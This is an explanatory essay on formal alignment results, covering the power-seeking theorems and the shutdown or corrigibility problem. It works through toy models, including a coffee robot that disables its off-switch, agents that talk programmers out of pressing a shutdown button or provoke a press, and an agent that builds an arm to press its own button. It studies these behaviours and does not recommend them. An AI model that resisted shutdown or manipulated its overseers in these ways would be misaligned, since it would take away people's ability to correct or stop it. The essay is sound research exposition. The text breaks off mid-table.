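# When a failed assumption in a formal alignment result makes the problem ill-posed

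## The two problems, and what it means for a problem to be ill-posed

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend. Two of the field's oldest concerns are that capable AI systems might gather power for themselves and that they might resist being turned off. Both concerns started as informal arguments about machines with goals. Researchers later proved theorems about both, hoping to find out exactly when the arguments hold.

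A theorem needs an exactly defined subject, and no real AI system has an exact definition, so the theorems are about idealized agents. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used agents that pursue some goal optimally as a stand-in for "highly intelligent agents", and left extending the results to real systems for later work. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists a similar limitation of the power-seeking theorems in general, which is that they assume an agent that maximizes, or has been trained to maximize, one particular kind of score. Real systems come from a long process of trial and error and are usually not optimal.

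A theorem can be true even if the agents it describes do not exist. The problem it was meant to clarify may then be as open as before, with one fewer argument bearing on it. Or the problem may only ever have made sense for the idealized agent, in which case people who keep working on it for real systems are looking for an answer that does not exist.

### The arguments before the theorems

The argument about power goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless someone explicitly counteracts these tendencies. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gave the example of a robot whose goal is to play chess. It will try to prevent anyone from turning it off, because it could then play no more chess. *The Basic AI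 Drives in One Sentence* (2016) shortens the argument to a version that a nine-year-old could explain to his friends.

Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that some things raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Survival is one example, because an agent with goals for the future can usually do more to achieve them if it still exists, even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates the claim that such things are useful from the claim that agents are likely to pursue them, because an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. For example, money would serve many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad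 would not rob a bank to get it.

The first problem is whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to take actions that maintain or increase their ability to achieve many goals, and whether they would do so at people's expense.

The second problem is about the off-switch. Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that people might keep machines in their place by cutting the power at strategic moments. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replies that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* explains that death is not bad in itself for a coffee-fetching robot, but the robot has reason enough to disable its off-switch because being switched off would prevent it from fetching the coffee.

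In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the resulting engineering task as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues goals competently. The last requirement makes the task hard, since a machine that does nothing is easy to switch off. The task does not arise for every machine. For example, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero does not model the possibility that people could shut it down, and it has no means of stopping them.

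The power problem is to make a prediction and the shutdown problem is to produce a design, and a prediction goes wrong in different ways from a design brief.

Neither argument convinced everyone. In a public exchange from around 2019, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Russell described a toy model in which a robot gets credit only for fetching coffee, a human might switch it off, and the robot can press a button that disables the human. The best plan includes pressing the button, which Russell called a simple mathematical observation. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher then at Facebook, replied that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. The neuroscientist Tony Zador doubted that attacking people would be the best plan, since people retaliate. Russell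 answered that it is the best plan in the model as stated. They were partly addressing different questions, since Russell was defending a result about a model, while LeCun and Zador were disputing what anyone would build and what would happen to it.

### A robot, a cup of coffee and an off-switch

A variant of Russell's model is small enough to work out in full, and it supplies most of the vocabulary that the theorems need.

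The robot is an *agent*, meaning anything that takes actions depending on its situation. It can be in one of four states: waiting with a working off-switch, waiting with a disabled one, finished with the coffee delivered, or off. While waiting with a working switch, it has two actions. If it goes straight for the coffee, it delivers the cup one minute later with probability 0.9, and somebody switches it off on the way with probability 0.1. Disabling the switch first takes a minute, during which nobody interferes, and the trip afterwards always succeeds. This is a *Markov decision process* (MDP), a model made up of states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and action.

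A *policy* is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each situation. Two examples are "always go straight for the coffee" and "disable the switch, then go." A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or outcome. Here the robot earns 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 for everything else.

The *discount rate* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much later rewards count. A reward that arrives after $t$ minutes is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. An *optimal policy* is one whose total discounted reward, averaged over chance outcomes, is at least as high as any other policy's.

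Going straight for the coffee has value $0.9\gamma$, from a 90 per cent chance of a reward one minute away. Disabling the switch first has value $\gamma^2$, from a certain reward two minutes away. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the values are 0.891 and about 0.980, so the optimal policy disables the switch. With $\gamma = 0.8$ they are 0.72 and 0.64, so it leaves the switch alone. In general, if the chance of a switch-off is $p$, disabling the switch first is better whenever $\gamma$ is greater than $1 - p$. Russell's version had the robot disabling the human for any chance of a switch-off, "however small". That is right if the precaution causes no delay, but if it takes a minute, $\gamma$ must also be high enough.

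Russell's point was that this calculation involves no hatred or fear. But the result depends on the robot's goal. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that a robot can have a reason to keep its off switch working if it serves a human's preferences and is unsure what they are.

A *utility function*, like a reward function, assigns numbers to outcomes, but it describes what an agent's choices favour, whether or not anybody used those numbers to build the agent. *Expected utility* is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If coffee has utility 1, no coffee has utility 0 and delay does not matter, then going straight has expected utility 0.9 and disabling the switch has expected utility 1. An expected-utility agent always picks the action with the highest expected utility, using the same utility function for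 every choice.

Engineers build modern AI systems by *training* a neural network rather than by working out an optimal policy. The network is in effect a formula with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which training changes in response to data and feedback. In training that uses rewards, the robot tries actions, the reward function scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring actions more likely. If nobody pressed the off-switch during training, or the robot never tried disabling it, then no reward strengthened the habit of disabling switches. The finished robot may be excellent at fetching coffee and still differ from the optimal policy in whether it disables the switch. Or it may match the optimal policy there, perhaps because it learned something general about getting past obstacles, and a person reaching for the switch counts as one. We can't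 determine which by comparing 0.891 with 0.980.

The idealization predates the theorems. Omohundro's talk already relied on a result from economics that any agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or else leave itself open to exploitation. For example, somebody who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste fuel. Omohundro expected self-improving machines to find and remove such flaws in themselves, and so become rational economic agents. The one-sentence chess version doesn't use this result, at least on the surface. If the result fails, it is not obvious how much of the informal argument fails too.

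### False, unsupported and ill-posed

The claim that a particular trained coffee robot will disable its off-switch could be false or unsupported. It is false if engineers put the robot in the situation and it leaves the switch alone. It is unsupported if the only evidence for it is the calculation above, which concerns a policy this robot may not have. The robot might still disable the switch in that case, because losing a reason to believe the claim doesn't give us a reason to think it is false.

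The history of geology has a good example of this. In 1862 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated the age of the Earth from the heat leaking out of it. He assumed that the Earth began hot and then cooled by conduction alone, like a solid ball, and got an age between 20 and 400 million years. His mathematics was sound, but his assumption was wrong. John Perry pointed out in 1895 that heat could travel through the deep interior much faster than Thomson had allowed, which would make the Earth far older. This left the claim that the Earth is less than 400 million years old without a proof, but the question of the Earth's age was still well-posed. The claim was shown to be false only later, when radioactive dating of rocks gave an age of about 4.5 billion years.

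An *ill-posed* problem is in worse trouble, because something is wrong with the question. Most questions have presuppositions, things that must be true for any answer to be correct. When a presupposition is false, nothing counts as solving the problem as stated. (Mathematicians also call a problem ill-posed when it has several solutions, or when a tiny change in the data makes the solution jump. That is a different complaint.)

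The standard example comes from physics. Nineteenth-century physicists generally held that light is a wave in a medium, the ether, which fills all of space. If so, the Earth must move through the ether at some speed, and it was reasonable to ask how fast. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths and looked for a shift in the pattern the beams made when they met again. The Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres per second, should have produced a clear shift, but they found almost none. Physicists could still treat this as a surprising answer to a good question, and some proposed that the Earth drags the ether along with it. They dropped the question because of Einstein's special theory of relativity of 1905, which does not require an ether. Since there is no ether for the Earth to move through, neither "zero" nor "we may never know" is a correct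 answer.

An alignment question that asks which utility function a robot maximizes would be ill-posed in the same way if the robot's choices fit no utility function. It is much less clear that the power and shutdown problems depend on such an assumption, since one can ask, without mentioning utility, whether a robot will disable its off switch.

### Two uses of "confused"

People who write about alignment often just call a problem "confused", and they use the word for two conditions that need opposite treatment.

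One is the condition of the ether question. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Wrong Questions* contrasts two questions that nobody can answer. The first is what went through Elizabeth I's mind when she woke on her fortieth birthday, which has an answer that is now lost. The second is why anything exists at all, and here Yudkowsky infers that the person asking is confused. A summary reposted by MinibearRex (2012), in *[SEQ RERUN] Wrong Questions* says that such questions have no answer on their own terms, and that one can only dissolve them by understanding the thinking that gives rise to them. LessWrong's glossary entry *Dissolving the question* illustrates this by asking whether a tree makes a sound when it falls in a forest where nobody hears it. The tree makes vibrations in the air and causes no experience of hearing, and once both facts are known, there is nothing left to ask.

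In its other use, "confused" means that nobody has yet managed to state the problem properly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, made resolving this kind of confusion the centre of its work and called it "deconfusion". MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018) compares the state of alignment to that of infinity before modern mathematics, when even the best mathematicians could not say without contradiction what happens when infinity is subtracted from both sides of an equation. Infinity was still worth studying, and later mathematicians found concepts that made sense of it. The update acknowledges that "we are currently confused about how to precisely name the alignment problem", and MIRI took that as a reason to work on the problem more.

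The 2019 debate about Russell's robot was confused in this second way, according to Alex Turner, the lead author of the power-seeking theorems. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner complains that nobody stated what they were debating. Turner says they should have fixed a task environment and their beliefs about the agent's objective, and then argued about the probability that seeking power is optimal. Turner adds that, depending on the danger one has in mind, the question might instead be how probable it is that a system *learns* to seek power. The theorem about optimal policies bears directly on the first question, but the fear is mostly about the second.

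Researchers who accept that trained systems break the theorems' assumptions have drawn four different conclusions. Turner came to think that the idealization had led researchers to ask the wrong question, and that reasoning about optimal policies was a misguided way to approach trained systems. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, as in the companion argument about power, that the claims are clear enough but lack support. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli set out to recover the power-seeking conclusion from weaker assumptions, which cover agents nowhere near optimal. Thornley treats the assumptions of the shutdown theorems as a list of places to look for a solution, because an agent that can be trusted to leave its shutdown button alone has to violate at least one of them.

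## What the power-seeking theorems prove and assume

All four conclusions depend on which assumptions the theorems make and how much of the proof relies on each one. The power-seeking theorems are the easier case to analyze, because a choice between candy, chocolate and a hug illustrates most of the argument.

Turner and colleagues first posted their paper in 2019 and revised it heavily before it appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. Early versions assumed that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. The final version replaces this assumption with a way of counting reward functions, which is stronger in some respects and easy to misread.

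### Power as average optimal value

The theorems are about Markov decision processes with finitely many states and actions. The transitions are fixed and the reward function is left open, so one can ask which actions are optimal across many goals. The agent collects a state's reward for every time step it spends there.

Suppose an agent can choose to eat candy, eat chocolate or hug a friend, and then stays in the chosen state forever. We don't know its reward function, so we give each state a random reward between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An optimal agent picks the state with the highest reward. The highest of $n$ such draws is below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so its average is $n/(n+1)$. The agent therefore averages a reward of 3/4 per time step with three choices, compared with 1/2 if it had only one.

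Turner and colleagues use this average as their measure of power, which they write in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday notion:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy earns from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't change that. The fraction in front turns a total into an average per time step, since totals grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

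One action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with higher POWER. POWER-seeking is a matter of degree, and an agent can gain POWER at one step and give it up at the next, much as people earn money to spend it. The definition doesn't mention anyone else, so an agent that gains POWER may or may not be taking it from people.

### When waiting is optimal

Now suppose that from the start, the agent can either go to candy and stay there or go to an extra state called "wait", from which it must move on to either chocolate or the hug. Going to "wait" counts as POWER-seeking, because the agent there can still choose between two ends (POWER 2/3), while at candy it has no choice left (POWER 1/2).

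It doesn't follow that waiting is optimal. That depends on the reward function, so the paper defines an action's *optimality probability* as the chance that the action is optimal for a reward function drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. In this example we can calculate it exactly. Per time step, candy is worth its own reward $C$. Waiting is worth $(1-\gamma)W+\gamma M$, where $W$ is the reward of the waiting state and $M$ is the higher of the chocolate and hug rewards. Since $C$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls below some number in that range is the number itself. The chance that waiting is optimal is therefore the average of $(1-\gamma)W+\gamma M$:

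$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{\gamma}{6}$$

When $\gamma$ is near 0, waiting is optimal for half of all reward functions, because the agent effectively compares the reward for one step of candy with the reward for one step of waiting. When $\gamma$ is near 1, waiting is optimal for 2/3 of reward functions and candy for the other third, because almost all of the reward comes from the final state, and two of the three final states are reached by waiting.

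### What "most reward functions" means

Nobody chooses a robot's goal by drawing random numbers, so a sceptic could reject the calculation from the start. The early version conceded that it could not prove much without the random draws, because a suitably tailored distribution can make any action look favoured.

The final version starts from any reward function and shuffles which state gets which reward. The reward functions produced by all such shuffles form the original function's *orbit*. "Most reward functions" favour waiting over candy if, in every orbit, at least as many members strictly favour waiting as strictly favour candy.

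If an agent maximizes its long-run average reward and gets 1 for candy and 0 for chocolate or the hug, we can write its rewards as (1, 0, 0). Shuffling these rewards among the three end states gives (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Candy is optimal for the first, and waiting is optimal for the other two. Moving the 1 to the start or to "wait" favours neither action, because the agent passes through those states only once. If the rewards are 10, 5 and 0, waiting is optimal in four of the six ways to assign them to the end states.

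The same definition applies to uncertain beliefs about the agent's reward function. These beliefs form a probability distribution over reward functions, and one can shuffle the states in that distribution too.

This is a strong sense of "most", because the claim has to hold in every orbit, not just on average across them. But it gives no information about which member of an orbit a real system would have. If engineers could reliably produce (1, 0, 0), it would hardly matter that the two shuffled versions favour waiting. Turner acknowledged a version of this problem in 2021. People reward agents for features they can observe, such as dots eaten in Pac-Man, and most shuffles of such a reward function scatter high and low rewards across states in no pattern anyone could write down.

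Turner also gave a partial answer for distributions that favour simple reward functions. Suppose a short program computes a reward function that makes candy optimal. A slightly longer program can compute the same function and then swap two states, which makes waiting optimal. Under a standard simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the weight. If the swap adds ten bits, the reward functions that favour waiting have at least about a thousandth of the weight of those that favour candy. Turner expected the real share to be much larger, since many different swaps would work. The proof shows only that the share isn't practically zero, not that waiting is optimal for most of the distribution.

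### How the proof works

In the candy example, the proof requires only one swap. If a reward function makes candy strictly optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward, candy has the highest reward of the three ends. Swapping the rewards of candy and chocolate gives chocolate the highest reward, which makes waiting strictly optimal. Each reward function in the orbit that makes candy strictly optimal therefore has a partner that makes waiting strictly optimal, and no two share a partner. So at least as many reward functions in the orbit make waiting strictly optimal as make candy strictly optimal.

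The argument doesn't work in the other direction. If the hug has the highest reward, waiting is optimal both before and after the swap.

The general proof has the same shape. It describes each of the agent's options as a list of how much discounted time the agent would spend in each state. Multiplying those times by the rewards gives the option's value, and an optimal agent gets the highest value on offer. The proof then goes through four steps:

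1. Discard every option that is never the unique best choice under any reward function. The highest value stays the same.
2. Relabel the states, in the options and in the reward function together. Again the highest value stays the same, because only the names have changed.
3. Check that the relabelled options of the weaker action all appear among the options of the stronger one. The stronger action may have others as well, and extra options can't lower the highest value.
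4. Count the orbit, by pairing its members as in the candy example.

Steps 1 and 3 rely on optimality, since they assume the agent always takes the best option it has. Steps 2 and 3 rely on symmetry, which requires the environment to offer, after the stronger action, a copy of the options that follow the weaker one. Step 4 is only a counting argument and would hold for any agent whose choice moves from candy to waiting when the rewards are swapped.

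The tendency to wait depends on both the agent's optimality and the environment's symmetry. A robot that goes to candy out of habit, whatever the rewards are, chooses candy under all three versions of (1, 0, 0), so it has no tendency to wait even though the environment is as symmetrical as before. If the agent is perfectly optimal but the hug is removed, "wait" leads only to chocolate, and when $\gamma$ is near 1, the reward functions split evenly between candy and waiting. Optimality makes the agent follow the reward wherever it is moved, and symmetry ensures that more of the places it can be moved to are reached by waiting.

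An agent can follow the reward in this way without being optimal, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later used this observation to drop the optimality assumption.

### Shutdown as a single state

Turner and colleagues apply the result to shutdown by representing being switched off as one state that leads only to itself. They prove that, for most reward functions, an agent that maximizes average reward doesn't end up in a given resting state. An agent can't leave the "off" state, so to avoid ending up there it must never enter.

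The early version uses a small grid from a standard AI textbook, in which the agent can come to rest in any of eleven states, one of which represents shutdown. With independent random rewards, each of the eleven is equally likely to be the best place to rest, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for 10/11 of reward functions. The paper adds that this holds "no matter how complex the preventative action". That is correct when $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, because delay then barely reduces the agent's return. With a lower $\gamma$, the delay can outweigh the benefit, as it did for the coffee robot.

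The fraction depends entirely on how many other places there are to end up. The coffee robot has just two, coffee delivered and off. If we move its reward of 1 from one to the other, we get one reward function that favours disabling the switch and one that favours leaving it alone. The theorem allows this tie. To get a tendency to disable the switch, we have to list more things the robot could do once nobody can stop it.

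The number of possible futures depends on how the modeller divides the world into states. One critic, in a public exchange with Turner, proposed adding a complete log of the agent's actions to the state. The possible futures then form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If rewards are independent random draws, every state has the same POWER, and the tendency to avoid shutdown disappears. Yet adding a log to the model shouldn't affect whether a robot resists being switched off.

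Turner agreed that the tendency disappears if one counts every reward function over the enlarged set of states, but argued that the goals people give to agents have more structure than random preferences over logs. The critic answered that the log was not special, since security camera footage could serve the same purpose. Turner replied that the log, unlike the camera, would have to keep recording the choices of an agent that had been blown up. The critic later added that in a deterministic world with reversible physics, the present state generally reveals the agent's past actions anyway. They did not settle the matter, but both accepted that the result depends on which reward functions one counts and over which states, so 10/11 can't be read as the probability that a real machine would resist shutdown.

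### More power does not always mean more often optimal

The theorems are not true by definition, as Turner and colleagues show with counterexamples. They may seem to be, because options are useful and an optimal agent does what is useful.

In the early version's example, the agent can go up to a state where it stays forever, or go right, through two intermediate states, to a fork with two ends. Going right has more POWER because it leaves a choice open. The rewards are skewed towards high values, so that a reward falls below $x$ with probability $x^2$, and the discount rate is 0.12. According to that version, going up is optimal about 91 per cent of the time.

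That figure appears to be a mistake. Going right is worth $Y = 0.88R_3 + 0.1056R_4 + 0.0144\max(R_5,R_6)$ per time step, where $R_3$ and $R_4$ are the rewards of the intermediate states and $R_5$ and $R_6$ those of the end states. Going up is worth a single reward, $R_2$. The chance that $R_2$ is at least $Y$ is one minus the average of $Y^2$, or about 51 per cent. The counterexample still holds, but by a small margin. It works because the distribution's median (0.71) is higher than its mean (0.67), and going right is worth something closer to an average of several draws.

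The final version has a different example, in which a large $\gamma$ doesn't help. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The long-run outcomes worth having from the lower-POWER state can also be reached from the higher-POWER state, but an agent that wants one of them takes longer to get there through the higher-POWER state.

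### The dispute over scope

The critic's larger complaint was that readers could not tell which environments the theorems cover, because the paper had about nineteen non-trivial definitions and no plain description of the conditions. The critic accepted that the theorems prove something useful but objected to informal claims that made them sound more general than they are.

One of the critic's examples is a chain of five states, the last of which represents shutdown. In each state the agent can stay or move to the next, but it can never go back. The first state has the most POWER because the agent can still end up in any of the five. But if rewards are independent draws, the first state has the highest reward for only a fifth of reward functions. For the other four-fifths, it is optimal for an agent that maximizes average reward to leave the first state immediately.

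Turner replied that the average-reward theorem doesn't apply to that choice, because the theorem compares actions that lead to separate sets of end states, and an agent that stays put can still reach all the later ones. Turner added that most reward functions still have the agent stop somewhere before the last state. Both points are correct. An agent can tend not to end up switched off without tending to keep POWER at each step.

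The requirement of separate ends excludes many cases. If the agent can reverse an action, it can reach the same ends whether or not it takes that action, so the theorem has no separate sets of ends to compare. Longer cycles can also prevent the theorem from applying. An agent might end up alternating between two states or cycling through three, and relabelling states can't change the length of a cycle. If the less powerful action leads to the environment's only three-state cycle, the other action can't lead to a copy of it.

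Chance is a bigger problem, because real environments are full of it. Turner and colleagues apply their result to Pac-Man, where running into a ghost ends the game in one particular final state. If one of the ghosts moves at random, dying now still leads to a certain final state, but no policy that keeps Pac-Man alive can do so, since the final state includes the ghosts' positions. The relabelling has to match the long-run frequencies of states exactly, and it can't match a certain outcome with a spread of possible ones. So the proof no longer covers the game, although hardly anyone would expect a random ghost to make dying more attractive.

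The paper describes its theorems as covering environments with randomness, and formally they do whenever the symmetry holds. The critic asked for an example with randomness at every step and did not get one in that exchange. Turner thought that an environment with almost the right symmetry should almost obey the theorem, but gave only a sketch of an argument and no proof. This seems a reasonable guess for Pac-Man, but the general claim needs an argument about how fast the tendency fades as the symmetry gets worse.

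The paper also suggests that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in a room, since an agent with an intact vase can still break it later. The critic replied that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, one can construct a mirror image that favours a broken one. Turner then narrowed the claim to most agents not breaking the vase *immediately*. The options argument supports only this narrower claim, which allows that agents may break the vase later.

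Turner agreed that the paper should explain its conditions better, but maintained that the theorems cover most of the environments people in the field think about. These include shutdown in particular, he argued, because a dead agent can't do any of the things a living one can. The random ghost example shows that this isn't quite enough, because outcomes can be separate and still fail to match.

### What each assumption does

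| Assumption | Where the proof uses it |
|---|---|
| There are finitely many states and actions | A best policy exists, and each orbit is a finite set that one can count |
| The agent observes the whole state | The agent can respond to every difference between states, so its options are all those that the environment allows |
| The agent knows how the environment works | The highest value includes policies that an ignorant agent would never find |
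| The agent is optimal | Discarding inferior options leaves the highest value unchanged, and adding options can't lower it |
| The environment has the right symmetry | A relabelling fits the weaker action's options inside the stronger action's |
| Every shuffle of the rewards counts equally | The final count of the orbit |
| The agent maximizes long-run average reward | Only the shutdown result and others about where agents end up, where it makes delay free |
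| The reward function stands for the agent's goal | No step of the proof |

An appendix to the paper shows why it matters whether the agent is assumed to know everything about its environment. Some policy has the reader buying a winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that the reader has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can go left, to two end states that are both easy to find, or right, to three end states, two of which each require one exact action out of $10^{10^{10}}$. With uniformly random rewards, an agent that knows everything has POWER 3/4 on the right and 2/3 on the left. An agent that learns by trial and error will never find the two hidden end states, so in practice it has only 1/2 on the right and gains power by going left instead. To know which actions to watch for in a power-seeking system, we would therefore also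 need to know what it had learned about its surroundings.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" cautions in its conclusion that "learned policies are rarely optimal" and that its results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power". The early version calls the results "currently ill-suited" for environments that the agent can only partly observe and for learned policies that are only nearly optimal, and leaves both to future work. Turner later noted that the proofs tolerate some departure from optimality, though it may have to be extremely small. The early version also says that the theorems have no bearing on how hard it would be to prevent power-seeking by rewarding good behaviour.

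Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row isn't needed for the mathematics. In the proof, a reward function is a list of numbers that determines which policies are optimal. To make a forecast about an AI system from this, one must also assume that the system has a goal and that the goal corresponds to a reward function its behaviour nearly maximizes. Neither assumption is a theorem, and writing down a reward function for training doesn't make either one true.

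## What the shutdown results prove and assume

The power-seeking theorems count reward functions because nobody knows what goal a future AI system will have. Researchers who study shutdown mostly start from an agent with a known goal and work out what it has reason to do about its off-switch. They don't have to count reward functions or decide which ones deserve equal weight, but they need other assumptions, which vary considerably between results.

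In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the problem its usual form. They call an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. Such a system lets people alter it or turn it off, does not deceive them, repairs broken safety measures or at least reports them, and builds new systems only if those are corrigible too. Shutdown is the crudest kind of correction, so they studied it as a small version of the whole problem and did not expect anyone to install the shutdown button they describe.

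### A button and two utility functions

In their model the agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. The programmers have two utility functions. $U_N$ is their first attempt to describe what the agent should do, and it may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. $U_S$ favours shutting down. (Writing $U_S$ would itself be hard. An agent halfway through constructing a building can't safely drop everything.) The task is to combine them into one function $U$, so that an agent maximizing the expected value of $U$ meets five requirements:

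1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the pressing.
3. It has no incentive to cause the pressing.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes $U_N$.

The obvious combination is to use $U_N$ if no one presses the button and $U_S$ if someone does. The difficulty is deciding how much utility to give the agent for shutting down.

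Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 from its ordinary work if nobody presses the button and $c$ from shutting down if somebody does. If the chance of a press is 0.5, leaving the programmers alone gives an expected utility of $5 + 0.5c$. The agent could instead spend some effort talking them out of pressing, which lowers the chance to 0.1 and the value of its work to 9. That gives $8.1 + 0.1c$, which is better than leaving them alone whenever $c$ is below 7.75. Or it could spend the same effort provoking them into pressing, which raises the chance to 0.9. That gives $0.9 + 0.9c$, which is better than leaving them alone whenever $c$ is above 10.25.

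Soares and colleagues prove that such thresholds exist in general. If the agent can make a button press less likely by accepting some loss, it will do so when the payoff for shutting down is low enough, and if it can make a press more likely by accepting some loss, it will do so when that payoff is high enough. The second failure may be worse, because an agent that can't reach its own button might do something harmful to get people to press it.

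In the example, any shutdown payoff between 7.75 and 10.25 keeps the agent honest. The range narrows towards exactly 10 as the agent loses less by manipulating. Even 10 works only while the agent's prospects stay the same. If it wins a lottery, its ordinary work becomes worth more than 10, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown. After a setback, its work is worth less than 10, so it would rather be shut down.

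### Paying the agent not to care

Armstrong's proposal, *utility indifference*, adjusts the payoff as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analyze, the agent gets $U_N$ if the button stays unpressed and $U_S + f(a_1)$ if someone presses it, where $a_1$ is the agent's first action and

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{unpressed};a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{pressed};a_1]$$

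The first term adds the utility the agent expected from carrying on, and the second subtracts the utility it expected from shutting down. The first action is then worth $\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid\text{unpressed};a_1]$ whether or not someone presses the button, so the agent won't give up any of that value to change the chance of a press. It also shuts down when the button is pressed, because by then $f(a_1)$ is fixed and only $U_S$ is left to maximize.

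But the same equation also makes the agent choose its first action exactly as a $U_N$-maximizer would if it were certain that nobody would ever press the button, so it has no reason to prepare for a press. For example, if the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machinery halt on a shutdown command would take slightly longer, it won't spend the extra time, however badly $U_S$ rates machinery that keeps running. This violates the fourth requirement. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but still makes the agent act on false beliefs, for example by taking bad gambles.

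The agent also has a reason to press its own button. Suppose $U_N$ is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, the formula gives 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails, then an unpressed button means the coin landed heads, and the formula gives 10. So the agent builds the arm, even though the arm doesn't affect how the coin lands.

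These results cover one way of combining two utility functions. Soares and colleagues wrote that "it seems possible" that no simple combination of this form will work, but they did not prove that every utility function fails. A general proof would first need an exact meaning for the fifth requirement. If "otherwise maximize $U_N$" means choosing as though the button will stay unpressed, the requirement fixes the agent's choices, and any utility function that produces those choices has the same defects. If it means something else, somebody has to choose that meaning, because a theorem can't supply it. So in 2015 the problem was confused in MIRI's sense as well as unsolved. Soares and colleagues themselves noted that the fourth and fifth requirements are in tension, and that it was unclear how much effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behaviour.

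A later paper, *An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility*, shows that no agent can robustly and coherently combine a weak form of indifference to an event such as shutdown with a condition called "sane pure bets", which constrains the agent's preferences between actions that make the event equally likely. This result limits only approaches that use indifference, and a solution might not use it.

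Expected utility is built into the 2015 model, and every theorem in the paper relies on it. Soares and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested that solutions may require "abandoning the utility maximization framework entirely", though they did not know what could replace it.

### Leave, Prevent or Cause

Thornley set out to prove something similar from weaker assumptions. His theorems describe an already trained agent, so they don't need a reward function or the doubtful step from that function to the agent's goal. They assume that the agent behaves as if it has beliefs and preferences, and that it reliably avoids any action it likes less than another available one.

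The First Theorem is about what Thornley calls a *shutdown-influencing state*, in which the agent can leave the button alone (Leave), try to prevent it from being pressed (Prevent), or try to cause it to be pressed (Cause). Prevent makes a press less likely than Leave does, and Cause makes it more likely. The choice affects nothing else. Trying to prevent or cause a press takes no time or energy, and what happens after a press, or after no press, is the same whichever option the agent chose.

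Suppose an agent gets utility 10 if the button stays unpressed and 4 if someone presses it, and the chance of a press is 0.5 under Leave, 0.1 under Prevent and 0.9 under Cause. The expected utilities are:

- Leave: $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 4 = 7$
- Prevent: $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 4 = 9.4$
- Cause: $0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$

The agent chooses Prevent. If we swap the utilities, so that a press is worth 10, it chooses Cause. It never has a reason to favour Leave, though it is indifferent among the three options if the two outcomes are worth exactly the same.

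An expected-utility agent is convenient for the arithmetic, but the theorem doesn't require one. Thornley's three theorems draw on the following conditions:

| Condition | What it requires of the agent | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available | All three |
| Transitivity | If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C | All three |
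| Backward Induction | It predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now | First |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | It doesn't care whether it tried to manipulate the button, apart from the results | First |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | It doesn't care about moving probability between prospects it likes equally | First |
| Better Chances | It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise, to a lower one | First |
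| Completeness | Of any two options, it prefers one or likes them equally | Second, Third |
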